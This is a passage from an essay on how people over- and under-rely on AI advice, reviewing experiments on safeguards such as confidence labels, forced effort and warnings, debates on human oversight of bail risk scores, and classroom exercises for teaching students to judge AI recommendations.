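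The table also suggests that forced effort made people worse at using correct advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Given how close the overall scores were, accuracy on the other three-quarters must have been about 67% with forced effort and 72% without it. This is a rough calculation, and the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, forced effort would lower overall scores with a more accurate AI. With an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, people who behaved the same way would score about 65% with forced effort and 69% without it.

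Forced effort has other drawbacks. Participants rated the forced designs 2.95 out of 5 for complexity, compared with 2.64 for the simpler ones. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Delays also add up. A judge with 60 cases in a day would spend half an hour waiting if each risk score took 30 seconds to appear.

The benefits were also uneven. Among participants who enjoyed hard thinking more than average, designs that forced effort reduced the share who followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient from 77% to 57%. Among the others, the share fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance. The people who enjoyed thinking seemed to benefit most, but they liked and trusted these designs less than the simpler ones, so they might be the first to switch the safeguard off. The others showed no clear preference.

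Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the few measures with a positive effect, but again cite only one study for it. Later work suggests that asking people for their own answer first can help or hurt, depending on how well they judge their own ability. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual puzzles before seeing an AI's answer. They adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, but only 36% of the time when they were most confident. This is sensible if confident people are usually right. But in a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, those who overestimated their competence tended to reject advice they should have accepted.

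Some users rarely accept wrong advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, wrong advice misled teams in only 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first, and teams missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from right advice. Adding a second AI could make teams miss right advice more often. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team missed the other AI's right advice about 65% of the time.

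### Flagging a case without giving an answer

A tool can also flag that a decision matters and leave the person to work out what to do. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players, from amateurs to masters. In some games an AI showed the best move at certain critical moments, and in others it only marked the moment as critical.

Both the alert and the best move improved play at those moments, and the best move helped more. But players who were shown the best move played worse in the moves that followed, while those who got only the alert played better. For expert players, the alert alone provided more than 70% of the benefit of knowing the best move, and for weaker players it provided less.

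A court tool might alert the judge to an unexplained gap in a defendant's record without labelling him "high risk". She can't copy a wrong answer if the tool doesn't give one, but she could still make an error of omission by reading carelessly when it flags nothing. The chess AI was also extremely accurate. A court tool may be less accurate, and if it flagged the wrong cases, it would waste the judge's attention.

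In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) propose a related design that gives people advice only when it is likely to help. This could reduce bad advice without discouraging anyone from taking good advice, but the system has to predict when a person is likely to be wrong. That is hard to do for a judge, because nobody finds out what the defendants she jailed would have done if released.

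### Warnings

The written warning that Wisconsin's Supreme Court required in the Loomis case costs almost nothing and is easy to add to a report. Its weakness is that judges learn the score may be wrong but not which scores are wrong, so those who take the warning seriously can only become more sceptical of scores in general.

Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested a warning about the limitations of machine advice on 878 American lay people with jury experience, using 50 past cases whose outcomes the researchers knew. According to Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, the warning changed people's estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, and how confident they were, but not whether they granted bail. It also didn't help them identify the defendants who reoffended within two years. Simplifying the warning's language and telling people how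 inaccurate the predictions were made essentially no difference.

The researchers then combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for right answers. This time people followed the advice less, but mainly when it was closer to the truth. One possible reason is that people doubt advice most when it surprises them, and advice that corrects a mistake is bound to be surprising.

Judges might respond differently from former jurors, but not necessarily better. A judge who has seen the same warning on 500 reports may no longer read it. With a more specific warning, such as "this score is often wrong about people who recently moved to the county", she would at least know which scores to doubt. The Wisconsin experiment provides little evidence about warnings of that kind.

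### How the safeguards compare

| Safeguard | Effect on over-reliance | Effect on under-reliance | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Lower if wrong answers have low confidence, higher if they have high confidence | Lower if right answers have high confidence, higher if they have low confidence | One recent experiment, with no group that saw no labels |
| Explanations | Often higher | Sometimes lower | Several experiments, which mostly agree that explanations add little |
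| Forced effort | Lower | Possibly higher | One fairly clear experiment, with mixed later evidence |
| Flag without an answer | No answer to copy, but people may miss unflagged problems | Not measured directly | One large experiment, in chess |
| General warning | Little change | Higher with the strongest warnings | One large experiment |

None of these safeguards clearly reduces acceptance of wrong advice without affecting acceptance of right advice. Stated confidence comes closest, but only if it is accurate.

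The main results on confidence, explanations and forced effort come only from lay people doing online tasks, and the results on warnings also come from lay people. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. The chess players are a partial exception, since they knew the game. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini say in *Calibrating Reliance* that doctors also often rely on AI too much or too little. But a safeguard that works on lay people estimating carbohydrates may not work on doctors, who know more, have less time and have more to lose.

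### Human oversight as a policy

Governments often require a person to oversee an algorithm without specifying how that person will notice its mistakes. Green (2021) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and found two flaws: the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies require, and requiring it anyway makes it easier for governments to justify using faulty tools.

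Promising human oversight can give people a false sense of security about a flawed tool. Suppose a county wants to buy a risk score that is often wrong about newcomers. Officials reassure residents who object by saying that a judge will make the final decision, but after the county buys the score, the judge fails to catch its errors. Green argues that this false sense of security also lets agencies and the companies that sell them tools avoid responsibility, because they can blame the person assigned to oversee the tool. That person may have had little chance of catching the errors. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him as saying that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

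People can also shift blame to the tool. Albright (2025) studied real bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. This fits the idea that judges follow recommendations partly because doing so protects them from blame if the defendant goes on to commit a crime. If so, the tool makes judges less worried about mistakes, even though the county is less worried about the tool because judges are checking it.

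Defenders of human oversight can reply that Green's first claim is too broad. Some of the 62 bail judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study did better than the algorithm they were overriding, and the cardiologists who used a medical language model usually noticed its made-up statements. No agency can anticipate every exceptional case when it approves a tool, so someone needs the power to override it. Oversight may also have benefits besides accuracy, such as letting a defendant ask a judge for mercy.

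Green's second claim depends on what the government would do without an oversight policy. Suppose a county is considering a tool that would wrongly send 100 people to jail each year. Overseers would catch 10 of these mistakes, and judges working without the tool would wrongly jail 60 people. If the county would have adopted the tool anyway, weak oversight spares 10 people a year. But if it adopted the tool only because the promise of oversight satisfied critics, 90 people are wrongly jailed each year instead of 60.

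The EU's AI Act is meant to address the first objection partly by making overseers aware of their tendency to over-rely, but awareness alone may not help much. Telling someone that people tend to over-rely is a general warning, like Wisconsin's, and the jurors who saw that warning didn't make better decisions.

Green proposes "institutional oversight." Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that any proposed human oversight will work. The agency could then go ahead only if the public reviewed and approved its case through a democratic process. Defenders of human oversight could accept much of this because it still allows human overseers. Requiring evidence that overseers can do the job seems reasonable when the agency uses their presence as a reason to adopt the algorithm.

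The requirement would have made a difference in Dane County, which started using risk scores routinely before it had the full results of its trial. But if a tool turns out to be good, waiting for evidence delays its benefits. In the meantime, a county that waits keeps relying on its judges' unaided decisions, which it may never have tested either.

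## Teaching the question through the case of the judge

A court can change how a risk score appears on a judge's screen, but nobody can redesign every chatbot people will consult over a lifetime. Teachers can instead try to give students a skill they can use from one tool to the next. The bail hearing is a good case for practising it, even for students who will never work in a court.

Students need no training to see what a man loses if he spends a month in jail, or what could happen if a judge releases someone dangerous. The judge decides alone, so a student can take her place. Her other aims also conflict with accuracy, since she has to give reasons that the defendant can answer and may want to show mercy. Weather forecasts would be a less suitable exercise because they don't judge a person who is owed an explanation.

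One drawback of the case is that the judge sees only a risk label, while most students get their advice from chatbots. Students who handle the label well may still fall for a fluent explanation, so a teacher should also have them practise with a chatbot.

### Detain/Release

Jason Tashea and Keith Porcaro taught a course on criminal justice technology at Georgetown University's law school. The readings for their first lecture on risk scores contained equations, and Tashea recalls that students responded to an introduction to regression analysis with "near rebellion". The following year the teachers dropped the equations and had students play the judge in an online simulation called Detain/Release.

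Each defendant appears on a digital card with a distorted photograph, a criminal charge, a short statement and the prosecutor's recommendation. Three labels on the card rate the defendant as a low, medium or high risk for missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. The student detains or releases the defendant and moves on to the next card. One meter shows how full the jail is, another shows how frightened the public is, and the run ends if either fills. When a released defendant misses court or commits a crime, a mock newspaper headline appears and public fear rises. In *Detain/Release*, Porcaro (2021) explains that he balanced the meters so that a student who detains everyone lasts about as long as one who releases everyone.

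The class took two hours. Students began by working alone on ten practice cases without risk labels. They then did three full runs in small groups, and between runs the teachers gave short lectures on bail, risk scores and the legal challenges to them. A screen on the wall showed each group's decisions as the group made them.

In one class, students detained 95% of the defendants labelled high risk for violence. Tashea found little correlation between detention and other items on the card, such as the defendant's statement, and he says other classes behaved the same way. At the end, the teachers showed students what happened to the people they had detained, including how many lost their jobs or pleaded guilty because they were in jail. Then they revealed that the labels were close to random. The simulation had assigned them without using anything else on the card.

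Few students had suspected that the tool had no formula behind it. Most assumed that it was imperfect and tried to work out which facts it had missed, so that they could correct for them. Porcaro wonders whether a real judge could tell a good risk score from one produced by a well-made "placebo machine".

The reveal is a little unfair to the students, though, because those who paid attention to the labels were right to do so. The simulation assigns the label at random but then uses it to set the defendant's chance of offending, and on the default settings that chance matches the label four times out of five. A defendant labelled high risk for violence is therefore nearly three times as likely to commit a violent crime as one labelled low risk. The only other thing on the card that predicts anything is the prosecutor's recommendation, which is itself based on the labels.

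Their mistake was not asking what "high" meant. If the simulation checks each released defendant once, the default settings imply that only about 2% of those labelled high risk for violence will commit a violent crime. Students who detain them all jail nearly 50 people to prevent one violent crime. (Another setting checks defendants repeatedly, which raises the risk.) A teacher could ask students to guess the 2% figure before revealing it. This might teach them more than hearing that the labels are fake, because real risk scores aren't fake, but people can misread their labels.

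*Detain/Release* (2019), a short notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, says the simulation conveys that the mere presence of a risk tool can reframe a judge's decisions, whatever the tool's quality. That may be true, but the class can test it only with a control group of students who judge the same defendants without labels. The ten practice cases are a poor substitute because students do them first, alone, while still learning the rules.

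The 95% figure may also partly reflect the prosecutor's requests rather than the labels. On the default settings, the prosecutor asks for detention whenever any of the three labels is "high". If the class used those settings, the prosecutor asked to jail every defendant counted in the figure, and students might have jailed many of them without seeing a label. Tashea found that the prosecutor's recommendation made little difference, which counts against this explanation, but he gives no numbers. The figure is also weak evidence of how real judges behave, since they have responded much more modestly to risk scores.

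The simulation allows a teacher to supply the missing comparison by randomly giving half the groups cards without labels. But even then nobody could count the students' mistakes, because the simulation, like a real court, never shows what the people the students jailed would have done if released. A teacher who wants to know whether students can tell good advice from bad needs cases with known answers.

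### A lesson with forty cases

The teacher writes 40 short fictional files and decides in advance whether each defendant would come to court if released. In the first lesson, students work alone, reading each file and predicting in pen whether the defendant would come. They don't yet say whether they would release the defendant, since the teacher couldn't mark that answer right or wrong.

In the second lesson, students get the same files with a tool's predictions added. The teacher tells them that the tool is right in 32 of the 40 cases, but not which ones, and lists the facts it uses, such as age, charge and number of missed hearings. Students write a final answer next to their first one.

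A few of the tool's eight mistakes should depend on a fact that the tool doesn't use, such as a hospital stay on the day of a missed hearing, so that a careful reader can catch them. Others should have no clue, because real tools also make mistakes that nobody could have caught. Some of the files the tool gets right should include a useless detail, such as the defendant's good manners, that tempts students to override the tool.

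Suppose a student answers 28 cases correctly on her own. She disagrees with the tool in 12 cases. The tool is right in 8 of these, and she switches to its answer in 6 of them. She is right in the other 4, but switches in 3 of them. She keeps her answer whenever she and the tool agree.

| First answers | Cases | She yields | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 24 | – | 24 |
| Only the tool right | 8 | 6 | 6 |
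| Only the student right | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Both wrong | 4 | – | 0 |
| **Total** | **40** | **9** | **31** |

She improved from 28 to 31 and will probably be pleased, but she accepted three-quarters of the right advice and three-quarters of the wrong advice, so she showed no ability to tell them apart. She would also have averaged 31 if she had stopped reading the files and accepted the tool's answer in three out of four disagreements, chosen at random. Copying the tool every time would have given her 32. As with the judge in the 100 cases, she could have beaten the tool only if more than half of her overrides were right, and only one of the three was.

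A single score sheet is weak evidence about a student. If she had kept two more of her own right answers, she would have scored 33 and seemed rather good at spotting the tool's mistakes. The teacher should therefore add up the whole class's results. Twenty-five students with similar first answers would have about 200 disagreements where the tool was right and 100 where the student was right. If the class switched to the tool's answer in 75% of the cases where it was right and 55% of the cases where the student was, the difference would be unlikely to come from luck.

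Students might also improve simply because they are reading the files a second time. To check this, the teacher can give a randomly chosen third of the class the files again without the tool's predictions. If those students also gain three points, the improvement can't be credited to the tool.

Afterwards, each student picks one override and explains it to the class. The class sorts the reasons into facts the tool lacked and facts it had already counted. If the exercise goes well, students will see that "he was in hospital that day" was a better reason than "he has missed a lot of hearings", because the tool had already counted the missed hearings.

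### Arguing the four positions

The score sheets measure only accuracy, so the class also needs a debate about whether a person should make the decision. Students imagine that their county is about to adopt the tool, and the teacher assigns each of the four positions to a group, regardless of what its members believe.

The group arguing for the better predictor can use the class's own results, especially if most students scored below 32. The group that wants to decide case by case can point to any students who beat the tool, and should explain what those students noticed. The group that says people can't trust a machine has to tell the county who will answer to a defendant the tool gets wrong. The group that wants to leave the decision to a judge could argue for releasing a defendant who will probably miss court, perhaps because he looks after his grandmother.

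The teacher can then change a fact and see which groups change their arguments. If the tool is right in 39 cases out of 40, at most one override would be right, which makes the argument for deciding case by case much weaker. The group defending a human judge should be able to say why the new figure doesn't matter to them, or admit that it does. If the county can't tell anyone how the tool works, the group defending the better predictor has to say whether a good record is enough.

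Each group should finish by writing down what would change its mind. This is fairly easy for the two groups whose positions depend on accuracy. A group that says no evidence would change its mind may be basing its view on what the county owes a defendant, and it should then defend that view directly.

### Other exercises and the new curricula

The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* describes an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools, which the Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, presented in June 2026. The interactive AILit Framework lists 19 competences in four domains, each with classroom activities. One competence, in the domain "Engage with AI", is to "evaluate whether AI outputs should be accepted, revised or rejected". This is close to what the 40 cases test, and under it a student can be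 right to accept an answer.

In one activity for this competence, small groups plan a tourist's visit to their town. The teacher hands out AI-generated restaurant recommendations, and students look for places that have closed or never existed. They then use their own knowledge of the town to decide whether a visitor would enjoy the rest. This teaches checking better than the 40 cases do, because students can look up a restaurant but not what a defendant will do. But students who can check everything don't have to decide how far to rely on the advice without checking it. A teacher could add that decision by letting each group check only three of ten restaurants, so that students have to choose which recommendations to doubt.

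Another activity practises a competence in "Manage AI", deciding whether a task suits AI at all. The teacher calls out everyday tasks, and students walk to a corner of the room marked "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" or "Not Sure". They defend their choice and change corners if a classmate convinces them. This works well as a warm-up for the debate, since it shows within minutes that students disagree about which tasks suit AI. It has no right answers, so it can't show whether anyone uses AI well. Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, stresses the framework's view that refusing to use AI can be a responsible choice.

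A third exercise comes from a workshop for French pupils that Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues designed and tested in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026). Small groups get a goal and a prompt (the text a user types into a chatbot). They predict whether the prompt will get a satisfactory answer, try it, judge the answer, and then rewrite the prompt or ask a further question. Pupils who use chatbots need this skill, but it doesn't carry over to the judge, who can't ask a risk score anything. The researchers have published their slides and script in French.

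None of these three exercises measures how often students reject good advice. A teacher could adapt the restaurant activity to measure this by making most of the recommendations good and counting the good restaurants that students cross out.

The OECD also plans to test media and AI literacy in 2029 as part of PISA, its international assessment of 15-year-olds. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of what the test will cover. The skill of judging advice falls mainly under "Analyse and Evaluate", which the draft defines as assessing the purpose, bias, relevance and credibility of content made by people or AI. Students at the lowest of three levels use basic strategies, such as checking who wrote something. Those at the highest seek out several credible sources and watch for their own tendency to favour what they already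 believe.

The draft emphasises doubt more than the framework does. It tells students to approach media messages with scepticism and verify them, and its three levels don't treat rejecting accurate information as a failing. This makes some sense for social media, where ignoring a doubtful post does little harm, but less for a diagnostic tool that is usually right. The draft is still open to revision, and PISA could test for this error by giving students some correct AI answers and marking down students who reject them.

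### Whether the teaching works

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 36 Estonian students in their last year of school solved eight maths puzzles. Each puzzle came with a real ChatGPT answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Beforehand, 17 students read a short introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. The other 19 also read about how it works, its limits and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes.

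| | Introduction only | Introduction and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 56% | 49% |
| Rejected right advice | 19% | 37% |

Participants accepted wrong advice less often, but that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected right advice more often, which is less likely to be due to chance, though the trial was very small.

Rejecting a wrong answer didn't help students much either, because they still had to solve the puzzle. Across both groups, students rejected wrong advice 69 times and then found the right answer only 22 times. Students who rejected right advice always lost the point, since the researchers removed ChatGPT's answer from the remaining options. On these figures, reading about ChatGPT's limits would have lowered a student's score by a little over half a puzzle out of eight. The drop would have been larger with a chatbot that was right more than half the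 time.

Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They also cite one by Chiang and Yin, who reduced over-reliance by warning people that a model performs worse on unfamiliar data. That warning specified when to doubt the model, which may be why it worked better than a general list of flaws.

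Clerc and colleagues tested a longer lesson, a two-hour workshop, in a study of 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15. The workshop was attended by 76 of them, and two days later all 116 worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, but the researchers didn't tell the pupils this.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
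|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 67% | 52% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 79% | 74% |
| Asked a further question after accepting a poor prompt | 28% | 59% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The workshop pupils checked more, and unlike the Estonian students they didn't become much more likely to reject good material. Their judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also depended more on how good the prompt was, as they should have. But the workshop group scored only slightly higher on the researchers' overall measure of how well pupils told good prompts from poor ones, and the difference could be due to chance. The workshop may have done more to make pupils act on their doubts than to make those doubts more accurate.

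Even the modest gain in scores is uncertain. The researchers assigned whole classes according to the school timetable, not at random, and they had no measure of how good the pupils already were at science. They also don't know whether the new habits lasted beyond two days.

Questionnaires would not have shown the change in behaviour. Pupils' opinions of AI and their ratings of how well they monitored their own thinking had no detectable relation to their performance. Knowing about AI may even make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than others did. To find out whether a lesson worked, a teacher should therefore count students' decisions rather than ask them how much they learned.

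### Marking both kinds of error

A lesson about AI's mistakes can easily teach students to distrust everything AI produces. Invented court cases and failed sums are more memorable than correct answers, so a teacher may show students only the failures. Puppart and Aru recommend that future lessons also cover what chatbots do well and which tasks they do better than people.

Distrust can look like good judgement if the teacher marks only over-reliance. Suppose a classmate of the student who got 31 cases right also got 28 right on his own, with the same pattern of disagreements with the tool. He has learned to be wary of AI, so he yields to the tool in only 2 of the 8 cases where it is right and in none of the 4 where it is wrong.

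| | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student who yields often | 3 | 2 | 31 |
| Wary student | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| Someone who copies the tool | 4 | 0 | 32 |
| Someone who makes neither error | 0 | 0 | 36 |

If the teacher counts only the wrong advice each student accepted, the wary student gets full marks, although he made more mistakes than his classmate. If the teacher also counts the right advice each student rejected, it becomes clear that he needs to accept advice more often and she needs to get better at choosing when to accept it. He can partly tell right advice from wrong, since he accepted a quarter of the right advice and none of the wrong, but he should have relied on that ability more.

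Students outside the laboratory also reject good advice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students using ChatGPT for quiz problems, found that they ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly in about 15% of attempts. They followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer in only about 4%. The lower figure does not establish the paper's conclusion that the students did not over-rely, because students can follow wrong advice only when they receive it, and a chatbot that is usually right rarely gives it. Still, a teacher who counted only over-reliance would have missed most of these students' errors in handling the advice.

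A judge who accepts a wrong prediction can release a man who then disappears, and one who rejects a right prediction can jail a man who would have come to court. The risk of jailing innocent people is therefore not a reason to treat over-reliance as the worse error, though some teachers may feel it is. A teacher who thinks needless detention is worse than a missed hearing should take off more marks for it, whether the student got there by following the tool or by ignoring it.

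Marking both errors still leaves a loophole, because a student can score 32 by copying the tool without reading any files. The teacher can close it by setting 40 new cases with a tool that is right in only 24, and telling students that figure in advance, as before. A student who would get 28 right alone but has learned only to copy the tool will drop to 24. One who has learned to compare the tool's record with their own will defer to it much less often than last time.
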